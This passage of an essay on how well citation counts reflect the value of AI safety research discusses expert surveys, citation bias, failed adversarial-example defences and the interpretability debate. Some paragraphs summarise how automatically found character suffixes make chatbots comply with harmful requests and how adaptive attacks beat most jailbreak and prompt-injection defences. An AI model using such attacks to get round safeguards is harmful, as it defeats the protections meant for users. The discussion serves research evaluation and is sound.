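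The REF results also apply only loosely to safety research. Thelwall and colleagues studied journal articles that UK researchers had submitted as their best work, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Each REF expert had around 370 pieces of research to score in about a year, so they must have read many of them quickly. They scored the research for originality, significance and rigour, and a paper can have all three without making any AI system safer.

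### How citation counts affect expert opinion

In 11 of the 34 fields, REF experts could look at citation data when they disagreed about a score, so some of the agreement between citations and their scores may be circular.

*Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of effect with an experiment that surveyed 9,380 researchers about papers they had cited. A randomly chosen 15% of the surveys displayed each paper's citation count and its rank among papers from the same field and year. Seeing this information lowered ratings of the less cited half of papers for overall quality, significance, novelty and generalisability, but had no substantial effect on ratings of the more cited half. The respondents had already cited these papers, so the effect might be larger on people seeing a paper for the first time.

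The same survey partly supports using citations to measure influence. A citation had an estimated 6.2% chance of reflecting a major influence on the citing paper if the cited paper had one citation, and a 15.6% chance if it had 1,000. Highly cited papers seem to have even more influence than their citation counts suggest. Fame may partly explain this, since researchers tended to find highly cited papers earlier in their projects and read them more closely.

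Self-interest can also affect expert opinion. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (2022) found that reviewers at ICML 2020 and EC 2021, a conference on economics and computing, gave higher scores to submissions that cited the reviewers' work. At EC, the expected increase was 0.23 points on a five-point scale.

Seeing citation counts pushes experts' opinions towards them, which weakens agreement between the two as evidence that highly cited papers are important. Disagreement is harder to dismiss because it occurs despite this bias. A fairer test for safety research would give experts pairs of papers from the same year, one cited much more than the other, with authors and citation counts hidden, and ask which paper did more for safety. Experts would still recognise the most famous papers, so the test would work best on papers they hadn't read.

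### Expert rankings of safety research

The most detailed expert ranking of safety research covers topics rather than papers. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of areas of technical research from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they rated how much they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each area's "promise" score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. Of the 105 areas in the survey, 76 had enough ratings to rank.

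The table compares some of these ratings with the number of papers the 2026 tracker found on the closest topic at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Conference topic | Papers | Closest area in the survey | Importance (raters) | Promise rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 13 |
| Interpretability | 657 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 60 |
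| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 65 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 32 |
| Monitoring | 53 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Evaluating deception, scheming and related abilities | 4.75 (4) | 3 |
| Control | 9 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 15 |
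| Model organisms | 5 | Studying misalignment through model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 22 |

Several topics with few papers rank above topics with hundreds, but the data are too rough to show that researchers are working on the wrong things. Only four people rated adversarial robustness, and if one of them had given it two more points on both questions, it would have risen from 65th to 44th. Different people rated different areas, and some may be harsher than others. The topics in the survey and the conference data match only approximately, and the conference data run for more than a year after the survey closed in March 2025.

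The questions also make the comparison difficult. A crowded topic might score badly on tractability because the obvious work is already done, even if that work was valuable. The importance question avoids this, but it is about how much solving the whole problem would help, so an area could score 5 even if every paper on it so far had failed.

The choice of experts also depended on publication. O'Brien and colleagues had picked papers as examples of each area and mainly invited those papers' first authors. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part. At most, there is no sign in the table that the topics with the most conference papers are the ones experts consider most important.

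*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a newer exercise, has similar limits. More than 20 experts helped identify priorities for protecting AI systems, and 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored them at a workshop. The exercise ranks importance separately from cost-effectiveness, which avoids some of the confusion about crowded topics, but it still rates priorities rather than papers.

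Reading lists do select individual papers, but the people who compile them usually start from well-known work, and a paper may be missing only because nobody on the team had read it. The former trader who used Claude to compile a database of nearly 4,000 safety papers judged that most of them weren't substantive, but this is weak evidence because the trader was new to the field. Claude also scored the papers for novelty and applicability, but the trader advised against relying on those scores. A language model has probably learned which papers are famous, so its scores aren't an independent check on citations.

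### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples is perhaps the best case of a popular safety topic with disappointing practical results. An attacker starts with an image x that a classifier f labels correctly as y, and looks for a small change δ that makes the classifier's error, or loss L, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

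The condition under "max" means that no pixel may change by more than ε. If ε is small enough, the picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier may label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. The worry is that someone could use the same method to cause errors in a self-driving car or a content filter.

The topic attracted a great deal of research, including most of the 4,406 papers in the largest cluster on Toner and Acharya's map. Many papers proposed defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and broke six completely and one partially. Most of the nine relied on hiding the gradient, which an attacker uses to find the most damaging changes to an image. The three researchers estimated the gradient by other means.

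Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke 13 more defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These were chosen as instructive examples, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they had passed peer review, and their inventors had tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, a review by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), likewise reported that no general defence succeeded against all attacks.

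Some of the topic's leading researchers are pessimistic about it. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr write that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and warn that another decade of work may also fail to produce meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr had broken many of the defences, so they knew better than most people how few worked.

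The main reply is that this research turned out to be useful for language model security. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted gradient-based attacks to text. The team searched automatically for strings of characters that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Strings found using openly available models also worked on some commercial chatbots. One team member, Zico Kolter, had earlier worked on proving that image classifiers could resist attack.

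Researchers also learned to test a defence against attacks designed to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this with 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates close to zero.

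The reply is convincing for the research on attacks and testing. Jacob Steinhardt made a related argument for including the first papers on adversarial examples in the donors' database, because they began a productive line of research. The reply is much less convincing for the many papers that proposed defences for image classifiers that soon failed. Those papers kept their citations and gained more from the papers that broke their defences. A citation total for the topic includes citations to both the failed defences and the work that exposed them.

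### The dispute over interpretability

Interpretability has more conference papers than any other safety topic, and safety researchers disagree about whether it deserves them. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. He and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that large models are too complex for people to understand by working up from small components, and that years of trying have produced little of use. They would rather study broad patterns in a model's internal activity.

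Defenders expect the work to prove useful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and first author on *Concrete Problems*, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand powerful models before relying on them. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. Neel Nanda more modestly aims for an understanding that is reliably useful, even if incomplete.

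Experts in O'Brien's survey were split in much the same way. Feature and circuit analysis, which means breaking a model down into recognisable concepts and the connections between them, had the second-highest level of disagreement of any area. Its seven importance ratings averaged 3.43, with a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit those figures:

$$\{5,5,5,4,2,2,1\} \quad \text{or} \quad \{5,5,4,4,4,1,1\}$$

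No expert gave analysing features and circuits a neutral 3. The experts agreed much more about validating and applying interpretability methods, which they rated highly. They seem to want interpretability methods that work, but to disagree about whether analysing features and circuits will produce them.

Paper counts can't resolve that disagreement. Hendrycks could use the 657 papers as a measure of wasted effort, and a defender could say that so many researchers wouldn't choose a hopeless topic. Counts are more useful for testing his explanation of the surge, for example by checking whether interpretability papers are more likely than other safety papers to have authors at Anthropic or to acknowledge the same few funders. The explanation is plausible, because Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative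 AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Even if funders caused the surge, they may have chosen a worthwhile topic.

Juric and colleagues found that interpretability was already the main source of growth in safety papers up to 2019, before Anthropic existed. This is weaker evidence against Hendrycks's explanation than it seems, because they counted research on explaining all kinds of AI systems, with decision trees and fuzzy systems among the common keywords. Mechanistic interpretability of language models is a different line of work and could have grown for different reasons.

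Juric and colleagues also doubted that explanations would help much with safety in the long run, because a system could give a plausible but false explanation. They thought value alignment, which tries to give AI systems goals that match people's, was more important. This was their own judgement, and they acknowledged they hadn't read all the papers they counted.

The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that test whether interpretability methods find problems that simpler methods miss. Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in such comparisons. One method's failures don't discredit the whole topic, but we would learn more from a few more such experiments than from another count of papers.

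### Why popularity and importance come apart

Popular topics often have cheap experiments. Suppose a paper costs $2,000 on one topic and $50,000 on another. A budget of $1 million pays for 500 papers on the first topic and 20 on the second. If every paper cites its topic's founding paper, the first founding paper gets 500 citations and the second gets 20, even if their ideas were equally important. An attack on a small image classifier can run on a single graphics card, whereas research on how a company should protect its best models may need the company's cooperation. O'Brien's experts gave access control (limiting who can use or alter a system) 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability.

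Papers also get more citations when they are relevant to a large neighbouring field. Riedel and Deibel noticed that papers on the borderline of their donors' database, such as those relevant to self-driving cars, had wider audiences and could dominate a ranking by citations. Even a good paper on deceptive AI has fewer potential readers.

Commercial usefulness helped RLHF spread to people with no particular interest in safety. But it can also make a safety method more important, particularly if the method is cheap, because a method can't make commercial models safer unless companies are willing to use it.

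Early fame can separate papers that started out equal. Imagine two equally good papers with one citation each. Each new author cites one of them, and chooses paper A with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b},$$

where a and b are the papers' current citation counts. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one paper will have at least three times as many citations as the other. Real authors also consider what a paper says, so this exaggerates the effect. But Teplitskiy's experiment suggests that citation counts do affect people's opinion of a paper, and *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016) speculates that researchers sometimes cite a top paper as a kind of public homage. It found that citation counts weren't a reliable guide to how much a paper had influenced a researcher's own work.

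Finally, researchers may aim for citations directly. *Citation Statistics* (2009) warned that authors, editors and publishers would find ways to manipulate citation statistics if assessment depended on them. Even without manipulation, there is a problem that Kousha and Thelwall point out: rewarding high scores can draw people away from important topics that get few citations. For example, a PhD student who needs a job might sensibly build a jailbreak benchmark rather than spend three years on access control. If fellowships and employers reward citations more than they used to, the correlation between citations and quality may be weaker now than when it was measured.
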